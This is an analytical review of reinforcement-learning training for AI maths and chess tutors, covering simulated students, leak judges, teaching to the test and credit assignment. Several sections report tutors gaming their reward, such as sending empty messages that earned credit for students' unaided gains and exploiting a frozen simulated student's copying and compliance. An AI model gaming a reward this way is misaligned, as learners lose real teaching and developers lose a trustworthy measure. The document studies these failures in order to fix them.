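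In the extreme case, which Macina and colleagues saw during development, tutors sent messages without content and were rewarded for gains that the student made unaided. Their correctness gate rejects such conversations, but a tutor can pass it and still help very little.

Real students do worse when a tutor keeps asking questions that don't help. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, studied 1,260 sessions in a university chemistry course. The tutor, which ran on GPT-4o, had instructions never to solve the problem and to give more specific hints after each error. The researchers counted students as stuck when they made a conceptual error, expressed uncertainty or asked for help. The odds of a fully correct next reply fell by 12.7% with each further turn a student stayed stuck. At that rate, a student with an even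 chance of recovering would have about a one-in-three chance after five more turns of being stuck.

Questions helped most when a student first got stuck and less with every turn after that, while responding to the student's error became more useful. After one of the tutor's scripted questions failed, students recovered 28.1% of the time if the tutor repeated it and 39.8% of the time if the tutor addressed the error instead. Students who dropped out early had typically faced repeated questions about concepts and never reached the calculation. The tutor didn't choose its responses at random, so harder cases may account for some of these differences. A correct next reply can also just mean that the tutor asked something easier.

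Forbidding a tutor to give direct answers doesn't teach it how to help. Ahtisham and colleagues took 150 moments when students had got stuck and replayed them to tutors with different instructions. A tutor with minimal instructions gave the answer directly in 50.7% of its responses. One told not to give direct answers asked a follow-up question every time.

Rules against leaking therefore need an exception for a student who stays stuck. The judge in *PEARL* can accept a direct explanation in that case. Eduardo's tutor may demonstrate the key idea on a different example if a student has genuinely tried and can't produce any attempt. For example, it could work through 3/4 − 1/8 with Ben and then let him return to 5/6 − 1/3.

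In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) used a simpler solution, limiting how long the tutor withholds the answer. They taught 400 American adults to write equations for fencing problems. In one group, a tutor running on Gemini 3.5 Flash asked guiding questions after each error, but stated the answer if the person hadn't found it after six replies. This group corrected 64% of their errors during the conversation. On later questions like those they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read explanations.

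The researchers had predicted no benefit. Participants found the sessions less frustrating than those with explanations, but the sessions took nearly twice as long, so extra time on the problems may account for part of the advantage. The experiment can't show how much the limit helped, because no group had a tutor that withheld answers indefinitely. But more than a third of the errors remained uncorrected by the end of the conversation, and without a limit the tutor could only have asked these participants more questions.

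## How tutors exploit flaws in the simulated student

Even if the judge caught every leak, a tutor could still raise its reward in other ways, because the simulated student is also a program with weaknesses. As with disguised leaks, training reinforces any habit that improves the student's test results, whether or not it would help a child.

### What learning means for a frozen model

When Ben learns to subtract fractions, his memory changes in a way that outlasts the lesson. The simulated students in TutorRL and Eduardo are frozen, meaning their weights (the numbers that store what a model learned in training) never change. Any gain on the post-test must therefore come from the text the model reads before the test problem.

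Text can supply a method that the model lacks, or it can make the model more likely to use one that its weights already contain. Llama solved the problem about *m*² − 2*m* + 1 in 6 of 16 attempts with no help, and a page of careful working in its notes might raise that to 10. The reward is the same either way, but a child who has never seen the method needs the first kind of help. Adding an unrelated problem to the post-test would help distinguish the two. If a conversation about quadratics improved the student's geometry just as much, it probably only made the student work more carefully.

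A frozen model also differs from a child in ways that a tutor could exploit:

- It copies perfectly. Any line of working in its notes can serve as a template during the test, which is what makes answer-echo laundering worthwhile.
- It forgets nothing while the text is in front of it, so a tutor earns nothing for going back over an idea.
- It doesn't get tired or bored, so a long series of dull questions does no harm.
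- It complies readily. Macina and colleagues even tell their student that it had best collaborate with the teacher, who has more experience in maths.
- It may already know what it appears not to know. A strong model with instructions to act as a beginner can suddenly "understand" after almost any explanation.

*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the last of these as a drift from novice to expert. The paper is about software in which people learn by teaching a simulated pupil. If the pupil is too competent, people may stop explaining and checking, and just accept its answers. In tutor training, the same drift would give the tutor credit for knowledge the student had all along.

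Eduardo's design does prevent a tutor from creating room for improvement by confusing the student first, because the researchers measure the student's solve rate before any conversation.

### Good and bad tutors with similar gains

If the simulated student responded to teaching as a child does, tutors that teach well should produce much larger gains than tutors that give answers away. In Eduardo's environment, the differences are small:

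| Tutor | Conversations with a leak | Teaching rating (1–5) | Gain on the new problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TutorRL-7B | 83% | 2.26 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 93% | 1.92 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 98% | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 4.75 (rated by itself) | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7% | 4.68 | 0.24 |
| Eduardo-27B | 9% | 4.50 | 0.29 |

Macina and colleagues report that every competent tutor's gain is between 0.19 and 0.29, each with a margin of error of about ±0.04. The untrained Qwen3-14B gives the solution away almost every time and has the worst rating in the table, yet its gain is statistically indistinguishable from Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

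The researchers call the simulated gain a weak instrument for ranking tutors and base their claims about teaching quality on outside benchmarks. They use the gain only to show that training improved what it was meant to improve, since the 27B tutor's gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29. That is sensible, but the same weak instrument also supplied the part of the reward meant to reflect learning.

### Rewards for doing nothing

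During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors send messages without content. These messages could earn a reward because the student's starting solve rate comes from attempts made from scratch, while in the post-test the student can read the thoughts it wrote down about a similar problem during the conversation. Its own working then serves as an example, even if the tutor contributed nothing.

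The untrained 4B model gives a rough idea of how much the student gains from its own attempts, because 70% of the model's messages were empty when they reached the student, and the student still gained 0.10. The other 30% may have helped, so a clean measurement would need a control tutor that wrote only "go on". Still, the tutors that mostly gave answers produced similar gains of 0.13 and 0.14, which supports the researchers' view that much of those gains came from the student's own attempts.

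It may seem odd that training would favor empty messages when good teaching earns more. The likely reason is that they are safe. Suppose that empty messages earn 0.10 and always pass the gates, while real teaching earns 0.25 if it passes and −0.2 if it fails. If teaching fails with probability *p*, its average reward is

0.25 × (1 − *p*) − 0.2 × *p* = 0.25 − 0.45*p*

This falls below 0.10 once *p* exceeds one third. Early in training, a weak tutor that often makes mathematical mistakes or reveals too much could easily fail at that rate, and it would then do better to write nothing.

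Macina and colleagues rejected such conversations at the correctness gate, read transcripts themselves, and had a separate judge estimate how much of the work the student had done independently. The reward doesn't separate the tutor's contribution from the student's. A rule against silence can't fix this simply by requiring the tutor to talk more, because letting a student work alone can be good teaching.

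### How closely simulated students match real ones

TutorRL's student was a model instructed to act like a student. In January 2026, Scarlatos and colleagues tested nearly the same instructions on GPT-4.1, along with other ways of simulating a student. They took real conversations between tutors and middle-school students on Eedi, cut them off before a student's reply, had each simulated student write the reply, and compared it with the real student's.

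| Simulated student | Same type of reply | Right or wrong when the real student was | Same mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, simple instructions | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning first | 58% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on real conversations | 67% | 57% | 7% |
| The same, then DPO | 68% | 58% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of the real student's behaviour | 51% | 68% | 19% |

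The last column covers only replies in which the real student made a mistake. Fine-tuning clearly made the simulated student better at matching the real student's type of reply, such as attempting an answer, asking something or just acknowledging the tutor. Simple instructions did about as well as fine-tuning on correctness, but mainly because GPT-4.1 nearly always answers correctly and real students do so more than half the time. No method reproduced mistakes well. Even when given a summary that included the student's actual errors, the simulated student made the same mistake less than a fifth of the time.

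We don't know how high these figures could go, because a child might answer the same question differently on another day, so even a perfect simulation couldn't match every reply. Three people with experience of teaching maths also judged a sample of the replies and found much the same pattern. The simulated students reproduced the real mistake 4% of the time when given simple instructions and 6% of the time after fine-tuning and DPO.

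The simulated students also differed from real ones in style. Real students wrote about four words per reply. GPT-4.1 wrote eleven, with correct grammar and full punctuation, even when it had an example conversation to imitate, and the model trained with DPO wrote only two. Some real students are terse, some write a lot and some constantly sound helpless, but with every method the simulated students hardly varied. A tutor trained on them would get little practice in noticing such differences.

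### Matching answers and responding to advice

Adak and colleagues point out that a simulated student can sound realistic but still react unrealistically to teaching. *StudentSim*, from Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois, therefore scores simulated students separately on fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity measures how well the simulation reproduces a particular student's answers, and responsiveness measures how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading a tutor's advice.

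The researchers built simulated learners for chess, English writing and maths. In chess, they first trained a small model on 100,000 examples from 100 players on the website Lichess, then adapted a copy to each of 30 other players using 1,000 examples per player. They compared the results with GPT-5.4, which read a description of each player, and with Maia2, a program that predicts the moves of players at a given level but can't read advice:

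| Simulated chess player | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maia2 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| *StudentSim* | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Fidelity here is the share of positions in which the simulation's move matched the player's. Matching half of a person's moves is impressive, since a typical position has about thirty legal moves.

The maths result is less convincing. The simulation had to pick the student's answer from up to four options and was right 64% of the time, against 61% for GPT-5.4. But 71% of the students' answers in the test were correct, so a program that always picked the correct answer would have scored 71%.

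### A chess tutor trained on a simulated player

The researchers then used their simulation to train a tutor to give advice on real players' bad moves. The reward depended on how much the simulated player's next choice improved on the bad move, according to the chess engine Stockfish. A second tutor trained in the same way with GPT-5.4 as the player, and a third had no reinforcement learning. Eight competitive players rated the advice for 30 positions without knowing which tutor had written it, giving 74 sets of ratings:

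| Training | Free of seriously misleading errors | Guidance (1–5) | Personalization (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the player | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| *StudentSim* as the player | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The second tutor's accuracy is lower by three ratings out of 74, which is very weak evidence that training with GPT-5.4 did any harm. The third row is 14 ratings higher than the second, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

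The winning tutor also had a different reward, so its success doesn't show that a more realistic student made the difference. The researchers multiplied its reward for the improved move by factors from two small classifiers, called heads, applied to its advice. One checked for errors about the board, such as a piece on the wrong square. The other checked whether the advice used the Socratic style, which means leading the player to the move with questions. Advice that was certainly in the wrong style kept about 14% of its reward.

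The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 had neither check. The two largest improvements were in accuracy, which the first head targeted, and in personalization, which the players judged for a student who prefers Socratic teaching. Guidance, which neither head targeted as directly, improved least. The researchers argue that such heads can't be used with a closed model like GPT-5.4 because its internals are inaccessible. However, the heads score the tutor's advice, not the player's move, so they could have run on the open model while GPT-5.4 chose the moves. That comparison would have shown how much the simulated player contributed.

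The experiment also used the general model trained on 100 players, not the copies adapted to individuals, so it did not test whether imitating particular students produces a better tutor.

### Learning from advice or just following it

A simulated student that does whatever the tutor suggests would score well on responsiveness, even if it couldn't learn. The measure compares the student's new answer with the correct one, not with what the real player did after getting the advice. That second comparison is impossible for chess because Lichess records contain no advice. Language models wrote the advice for the study, always steering towards the engine's best move.

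Every training example with advice ends with the student making the correct move. A version of the student trained without these examples had a responsiveness of 0.17, and making them 2.5% of the training mix raised it to 0.83. The model may have learned to reason from advice, but it also learned that the correct move normally follows a tutor's message. Advice that explained the mistake and its correction worked 99.6% of the time. Socratic questions worked 76% of the time, which is better evidence of reasoning because they didn't name the move.

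The researchers defend their measure by citing dynamic assessment, a kind of educational testing that looks at how close a learner gets to the right answer with help. They also argue that a tutor can't learn from a student who never reacts. Both points are fair, and Maia2 would be useless for this purpose. But a student who reacts too readily also gives the tutor poor feedback. A muddled explanation earns almost as much reward as a clear one, as long as both point to the right move. The tutor also gets more reward for giving the answer than for asking questions, as in TutorRL. If a tutor earned one point per corrected move, naming the move would earn about 0.996 points on average and asking questions 0.76. The style head, included partly to encourage questions, would have worked against this incentive.

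All the advice in the responsiveness test was meant to lead to the right answer, so a high score doesn't show whether the simulated student would reject a bad suggestion. A stricter test would include wrong or irrelevant advice. An even better test would compare what the simulated student does after a particular message with records of what real students did. The researchers say future datasets could include such records. In the meantime, they suggest reducing the share of Socratic examples to model a student who ignores Socratic prompts.

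### Building better students

Macina and colleagues trained tutors of four sizes with a student that makes real mistakes instead of pretending to. But a tutor trained this way may fit its teaching to one model's peculiarities, as happened when the calculated lesson used a 2 to teach a 1. Reassuringly, the 27B tutor also taught well with a different student, Gemini 3.7 Flash. A judge gave it 0.96 out of 1 for scaffolding, compared with 0.60 for the untrained model.

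The simulated student in *PEARL* has an explicit record of what it knows. A language model lists the pieces of knowledge that a problem requires, and fixed rules determine which depend on which. The student starts with some of them mastered and has a profile covering activeness, perseverance, comprehension, expression and attention. At each turn, the program chooses a type of behaviour that fits the student's knowledge and profile, such as a partial answer or a request for help, writes the reply, and then updates the record. Developers can therefore change what a student knows without changing how the student behaves.

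The researchers tested this student more thoroughly than most. Experts who compared its replies with real ones from Eedi identified the real reply 61.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two older simulated students were slightly easier to spot, at 63.3% and 65.3%. It also showed a wider range of behaviour, including some frustration, which the older ones never showed. But 48% of its replies expressed uncertainty or confusion, while only 4.5% were incorrect attempts and 1.7% showed a misconception, so a tutor gets more practice at reassuring this student than at correcting it.

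The trained tutor kept its advantage over the original model when the researchers replaced the simulated student. It led by 13.3 points with the student used in training, and by 11.0 and 14.9 points with the two older ones. This is good evidence that the tutor does not exploit quirks of one simulation, but weaker evidence that it does not exploit flaws all three share, because each is a language model acting as a student and the scores come from a judge rather than a test of what the student learned.

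Training the simulated student on real records has produced the closest match to real behaviour so far, but its value for tutoring is mostly untested. Scarlatos and colleagues measured only how realistic their fine-tuned students were and did not train a tutor with them. They also warn that a simulated student trained against automatic measures of realism can learn to exploit errors in those measures, so reward hacking can begin before the tutor is trained. The idea behind *Simulating Novice Students* is to remove knowledge from a model's weights and let it relearn. This would address the problem of hidden knowledge more directly, though the method is meant there to create students for people to teach.

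Macina and colleagues propose training against a varied group of student models, but they have not tried it. The closest test is Sherpa, whose tutor did much better after training with students who wanted different kinds of help. However, those students did not differ in how they make mistakes.

Records of real learners could supply more of that variety. In *To Align Long, Plan Short*, Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated students using records of 249 players of a physics game and 234 users of a pharmacy simulation. They took six behaviour profiles for the game from earlier research and derived five for the pharmacy by grouping users who behaved alike. A language model that chose one action at a time tended to drift away from its assigned profile. Their model stayed closer by planning a short stretch of behaviour before carrying it out. With only three real examples per profile,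 it still produced believable behaviour but covered less of the range that real students showed. Tutors often most need practice with rare behaviour because, as Radmehr and colleagues note, it often belongs to the students whom extra help is meant to reach. They have not yet used these simulated students to train a tutor.

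## Teaching to the test

Even if the judge caught every leak and the simulated student responded to teaching exactly as a child would, the reward would still depend on one problem given a few minutes after the lesson. Ben could solve 7/8 − 1/4 and forget the method by next month, or decide that he never wants to see a fraction again. Training on that test does nothing to prevent either outcome, and it can make them more likely by rewarding the tutor for spending its time on immediate performance instead.

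### How a bonus moves effort

Economists have studied this problem in pay tied to measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking in favor of the basic skills on the exam.

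A small example shows how the opponents could be right. A teacher has ten hours a week to divide between basic skills, which are on the test, and reasoning, which isn't. In each, students gain 10 × √hours points, so extra hours on the same skill help less and less. The teacher cares equally about a point of either. The school then adds a bonus worth *b* to the teacher for every point on the test, so the teacher maximises

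(1 + *b*) × basic-skills points + reasoning points

The best choice is to spend (1 + *b*)² times as long on basic skills as on reasoning:

| Bonus *b* | Hours on basic skills | Hours on reasoning | Basic-skills points (tested) | Reasoning points (untested) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 28.3 | 14.1 | 42.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |

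With the bonus, the test score rises by a third, but students learn less overall and their gains in reasoning fall by more than half. This happens even though nobody cheats and the test measures basic skills perfectly.

Fixing the hours at ten leaves out the supporters' main argument, that a larger bonus gets teachers to work more. If the teacher worked 12.5 hours because of the larger bonus, students would gain as many points in total as they did without it, but only half as many in reasoning.

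Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for work in which the worker finds an hour on one task and an hour on another equally burdensome. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the effort to it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This assumes that people will willingly do some of the work without a bonus. The argument also weakens if teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, because a bonus for the tested skill then helps both.

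Eduardo's tutor can send at most 11 messages in a conversation, so each message it uses on a question leaves fewer for anything else. It also has no teacher's conscience to keep it working on untested skills. The closest thing it has is the habits it had before training. Some training methods help preserve those habits by penalizing the model for moving away from its original version, but Macina and colleagues switched that penalty off.

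### One district's maths scores

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, checked whether rising test scores reflected wider learning in a large, poor urban school district. The district had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another after 1986, and it published each school's results. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test again to a sample of third-graders. Scores are in grade equivalents, where 0.1 is one month of school:

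| Year and test | Median school's maths score |
| --- | --- |
| 1986, old test | 4.25 |
| 1987, new test | 3.7 |
| 1990, new test | 4.3 |
| 1990, old test again | 3.83 |

The district's own figures showed that scores dropped when the test changed and then fully recovered. But on the old test, its schools scored about four months lower than they had before.

Comparing the same children's results on both tests gives clearer evidence. In maths, the median child ranked at the 67th percentile nationally on the new test but at the 51st on the old one, after the researchers adjusted for the tests' different ages. In another sample, children scored 15 percentile points lower on a test that covered the same content with different types of question. The researchers had tried this test in other districts to allow for its harder format.

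Lack of effort on a test that didn't count probably wasn't the reason for the children's lower scores. To check, the researchers gave some of them a parallel form of the district's current test, with new questions built to the same design, and the median was the 78th percentile on both versions. What the children had learned carried over to new questions of a familiar design, but much less to a different test of the same subject. Eduardo's post-test resembles the parallel form, because its new problem keeps the structure of the old one.

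The results for reading were less consistent, with the median child at the 42nd percentile on the new test and the 38th on the old. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of the theory that high stakes inflate scores, objects that the study was one quasi-experiment in an unnamed district with unnamed tests. That is a fair reason not to apply the exact numbers elsewhere. The researchers had promised the district anonymity to get it to take part, so outsiders can't examine the tests. They also inferred the cause from scores and didn't watch lessons, though the gap in maths is hard to explain without some narrowing of teaching. Lorrie Shepard, one of the researchers, writes in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that early studies found such narrowing, with teachers not spending time on higher-order thinking when tests covered only simple skills.

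### What Eduardo's tutor stopped doing

Macina and colleagues had a judge model classify the moves of their 27B tutor in 100 tutoring scenes, using 13 types. The comparison with the untrained model shows which kinds of teaching grew and which shrank:

| Teaching move | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
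| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Assigning independent work | above 0% | 0.0% |
| Affirmations | 1.7% | 2.0% |

Asking for reasons helps because only the student's own words remain in view during the post-test. In one scene, the student had to decide whether Katie's sequence, which adds 2 each time, or Tom's, which doubles, was arithmetic. The untrained model explained the difference itself, and the student replied "Okay," which could not help on a new problem. The trained tutor asked what the key difference was, and the student gave an explanation that could help, saying that adding two each time made Katie's sequence arithmetic.

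Macina and colleagues stress that nothing in the reward refers to this move, and that hints or analogies could also have passed the gates. But the tutor's instructions during training did suggest it, by saying that students remember best what they put into their own words. The researchers compared moves only before and after the full method, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the masked test.

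Guiding questions also get the student to write down steps that may help later. On a single-problem test, a useful step earns the same credit whether the student chose it or the tutor's question led straight to it. The increase therefore has both benefits and drawbacks for a child who needs to learn to choose steps.

The tutor explained nearly four-fifths less, probably because an explanation gets no reward unless it affects what the student writes, and one that reveals too much fails the handover gate.

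Independent work disappeared because its benefits come later. A teacher who has helped Ben with one fraction problem would normally let him try the next few with less help. Macina and colleagues point out that the benefits of this appear across several problems, while their training conversations cover only one. The student doesn't work alone until the post-test, when the tutor can no longer respond to the result. A practice problem during the conversation might still leave useful working in the student's notes, but asking questions probably produces them sooner.

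Training left affirmations about as rare as before, because encouragement can't raise the simulated student's test result.

Neither encouragement nor independent work earned a reward, but training removed only the independent work. This is probably because encouragement fits into the same message as a question, while independent work takes up a turn. Similarly, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for one task reduces effort on another only if the two tasks compete.

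Lost habits could be difficult to restore with instructions. When the researchers gave both models the criteria for good teaching, the untrained model's mix of moves changed considerably, but the trained tutor's hardly changed. They count this as a strength, because the trained tutor teaches well without the criteria. The result also suggests that the trained tutor responds less to requests for a different style. With the criteria, the trained tutor's score for rigour rose from 0.44 to 0.67, while the score of Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training, rose from 0.48 to 0.92.

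### From the same problem to wanting more

Later and less familiar tests reveal more of what a student has gained:

| Test | What it can reveal | Use as a training reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same problem | The student can now solve this problem | TutorRL, Sherpa and the chess tutor in *StudentSim* |
| Near transfer | The method also works with new numbers or a new story | Eduardo |
| Far transfer | The student recognises the idea in a different setting | Apparently none among conversational tutors |
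| Delayed retention | The student can still do it days or weeks later | Programs that schedule practice |
| Willingness to continue | The student comes back for more | Programs that choose activities |

For Ben, an example of near transfer is solving 7/8 − 1/4. Far transfer might be subtracting 45 minutes from 2 hours, which also requires finding a common unit. The last row measures something different from the others, because a student can enjoy coming back without learning much.

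Gains are much smaller on a new problem, even one that is nearly a copy of the tutored problem. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the tutor, Eduardo's simulated student gained 0.41 on the tutored problem and 0.21 on the new one, both with the tutor's words hidden. Training rewarded the 27B tutor for gains on new problems, and it raised those gains by 0.07. Gains on tutored problems rose by only 0.02, which is within the margin of error.

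Researchers have begun to use more distant tests to evaluate tutors, if not to train them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, measured how students did on the next study unit the same day. Among students who had needed support, those tutored by a human or by LearnLM did better than those given fixed hints. Still, Adak and colleagues found that evidence on delayed retention is especially thin.

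### When the better lesson scores worse

The timing of a test can reverse the ranking of two lessons. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment in which people learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of shape. One group practised one kind at a time, and the other practised them in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the second did better a week later. In another experiment, students learned French vocabulary either for 30 minutes in one day or for 10 minutes on each of three days. They did equally well straight afterwards, but those who had spread out their study remembered more after a week.

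A made-up example shows how this could mislead training. Suppose students recall everything right after a concentrated lesson, but their recall halves every two days. Right after a spaced lesson, they recall only 80%, but their recall halves every seven days. Students would then recall more from the concentrated lesson on any test within about 22 hours. A tutor rewarded for same-day recall would therefore learn to give the concentrated lesson, even though students would recall only 9% of it after a week, compared with 40% of the spaced lesson.

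Delaying the test wouldn't measure retention in TutorRL or Eduardo, because the frozen student would read the same notes and give the same range of answers a month later. Rewarding retention requires either real students or simulated ones that forget.

Such simulations exist for facts and vocabulary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning of Marked Temporal Point Processes* (2018) trained a program to schedule reviews and based its reward on what a simulated student recalled at a set time after studying ended. Reddy, Levine and Dragan had also used deep reinforcement learning to schedule reviews, but they tested their method only on simulated students, according to *DAS3H* (2019). A good forgetting curve is much easier to obtain for vocabulary, such as German nouns, than for a skill, such as knowing when to use a common denominator.

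### What to reward and how broadly to teach

Data from real students confirm that the best help to give depends on the reward. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, studied an online science program that shows a hint, a definition or another form of help after a wrong answer, then lets the student try again. They estimated the effects of more than 43,000 pieces of help on several outcomes. The help that most improved the second attempt was not always the best for later questions.

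The researchers therefore had an algorithm choose a suitable objective for each question, to improve both the second attempt and the practice session as a whole. In a live comparison of 166,000 sessions, the resulting choices produced significantly better outcomes than random ones. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation could give, though success later in the same session is still a short-term measure.

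The reward also affects how many topics a program covers. Suppose a student gets 90% of fraction problems and 30% of ratio problems right, and one more practice session would raise either score by 10 points. If the reward is the average of the two scores, it will be 65% whichever topic the student practices. If the reward is instead the score on problems that need both skills, and success on each skill is independent, practicing fractions gives 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 and practicing ratios gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the reward favors practicing the weaker topic.

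But the best choice also depends on how the student learns. If practising fractions also raised the ratio score by 10 points, it would give 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40, and the same reward would favor more fractions practice. So developers can't tell from the reward alone whether a program will teach broadly or narrowly.

Time spent reviewing old material also leaves less for new material. In *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that most earlier systems reward new material and neglect review. Their program chooses the next item for a language learner to study, and its reward counts both new knowledge and retention. It also accounts for the chance that the learner will quit. For example, a demanding plan that teaches 10 words per session and brings learners back 80% of the time teaches 50 words on average before they quit, while an easier plan with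 7 words per session and a 90% return rate teaches 70.

In evaluations based on 23 million records from 33,700 learners, their program beat others on course completion, final test scores and the share of material covered. This program and Ruan and colleagues' guide, which lost points when a child quit, show that developers can include a student's willingness to continue in the reward, though neither program had to hold an open conversation.

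### A test worth teaching to

Supporters of school testing reply that teaching to a test is fine if the test is good enough. As Koretz and colleagues put the argument, focusing on a test's content is good as long as teachers concentrate on broad knowledge and skills rather than particular questions. Their maths results suggest that the district's teachers had not done this.

Changing the test doesn't necessarily stop teachers from teaching to it. Kentucky introduced its own state assessment in the 1990s as part of a school reform. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) report in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that teachers changed their teaching broadly but also prepared students specifically for the test. The teachers attributed the early rise in scores much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge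 or skills. These were teachers' opinions, but they had little reason to understate their own schools' progress.

The reply is stronger for AI tutors than for schools. School tests are expensive to write, and teachers can learn their style over several years. A developer can cheaply generate thousands of new problems and never show them to the tutor. But a tutor can adapt to a predictable test format without seeing the problems, and Eduardo's test is always one rewritten problem straight after the lesson.

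A test worth teaching to would need to vary that pattern. Some conversations could lead to a near copy, others to a problem in an unfamiliar setting or one that combines several topics. Lessons would need to cover several problems, so that reducing help early could lead to better results later. The simulated student would need to be able to forget and to give up. Developers would also need a separate test that is never used in the reward, to serve the purpose the old test served in 1990.

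This would take a lot of compute, partly because lessons usually help less on problems unlike the ones taught. If a lesson raises success by 20 percentage points on a near copy but only 5 on a less familiar problem, detecting the smaller effect as reliably takes about 16 times as many attempts. Eduardo's 16 attempts per conversation would become 256.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two options for when no measure is good enough. An employer can restrict what workers do instead of paying for results, or give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Developers of a tutor could require every lesson to include a problem the student solves alone, whatever the reward. They could also leave the conversation to the trained tutor and have a separate program decide when to bring a topic back and how much help to allow.

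## Deciding which turns of a conversation deserve the reward

Eduardo's tutor can send up to 11 messages before the student takes the post-test, and the tutor then gets a single reward for all of them. Even a perfect test would not show which messages produced the result. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covers 56 core methods for solving it in language models. TutorRL and Eduardo use the simplest approach, which gives every message in a conversation the same credit.

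### The same credit for every message

GRPO turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a tutor holds four conversations about 5/6 − 1/3 with a simulated student who, like Ben, starts from 4/3. The judge accepts all four, and the student then solves the problem in 7, 4, 3 and 2 of 8 attempts. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.234:

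| Conversation | Reward | Distance from average | Advantage of every message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.875 | +0.375 | +1.60 |
| B | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.53 |
| D | 0.250 | −0.250 | −1.07 |

In conversation A, the tutor first asked how the student had got 4/3. It then told the student to do the same thing to the top and the bottom, which was the mistake the student had already made. It recovered by asking whether 4/3 could be right and what size of piece would fit both fractions. The bad advice gets +1.60, the same as the two questions that corrected it. If conversation D opened with the same question as A, that question gets −1.07 there, regardless of what went wrong later.

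These errors tend to cancel out over many conversations, because bad advice appears more often in conversations that end badly. But this takes a lot of data. If one kind of message raises the solve rate by 0.1, while everything else makes rewards vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, training would need about 72 conversations with the message and 72 without it before the difference reached two standard errors. And if all four conversations in a group open with the same question, its advantages add up to zero, so the group provides no evidence about whether the question is good.

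Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* that such coarse credit often makes training unstable when tasks have many turns.

### How TutorRL and Eduardo cope

Both methods reduce the noise, but neither identifies which messages were useful. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues leave the student's messages out of the update because a successful conversation would otherwise also train the tutor to write like the student, including the student's mistakes.

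They also don't discount rewards. A discount factor γ below 1 makes a reward worth less the later it comes. With γ = 0.9, the first of eight tutor messages would get less than half the credit of the last. This would suit tutoring poorly, because an opening question about the student's thinking may determine how useful everything after it is.

Eduardo samples 16 conversations per group, compared with TutorRL's 8, so its group average is steadier. It also uses 16 attempts at the post-test, which gives a steadier solve rate. For a student that solves a problem half the time, the standard deviation of the measured solve rate falls from 0.18 with 8 attempts to 0.125 with 16.

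Eduardo also relies on DPPO to limit how far token probabilities can move. Macina and colleagues estimate that a typical conversation has eight tutor messages of about 200 tokens each, including private reasoning, so one advantage pushes about 1,600 tokens in the same direction. Part of the training uses conversations from a slightly older version of the tutor. With the limit set at 0.1, DPPO can drop a token from the update if its probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.65 since the tutor wrote it, so a few noisy rewards can't change the tutor too much at once. But the bad advice in conversation A still gets the same advantage as the good questions.

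### Learning which kind of message to send

Another approach is to give the tutor far fewer choices. *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy with four actions: instruct, encourage, ask a question, or bring a distracted student back to the problem. A language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then writes a message of the chosen kind.

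The policy receives a list of 25 numbers describing the conversation instead of its text. Some of the numbers are Claude's answers to fixed questions, such as whether the student has written an equation, sounds frustrated or has gone off topic. The rest are the turn number, running counts of questions and the outputs of two classifiers that detect mathematical content and reasoning. The list stays the same length however long the conversation gets, so the policy can be trained without a graphics processor.

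For training data, Claude wrote 3,000 whole conversations about one problem on average speed, playing both tutor and student. A conversation earns +1 when the student solves the problem and −1 if the student hasn't done so by the turn limit. The policy learns a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, by moving it towards

reward now + γ × the highest *Q* in the next state

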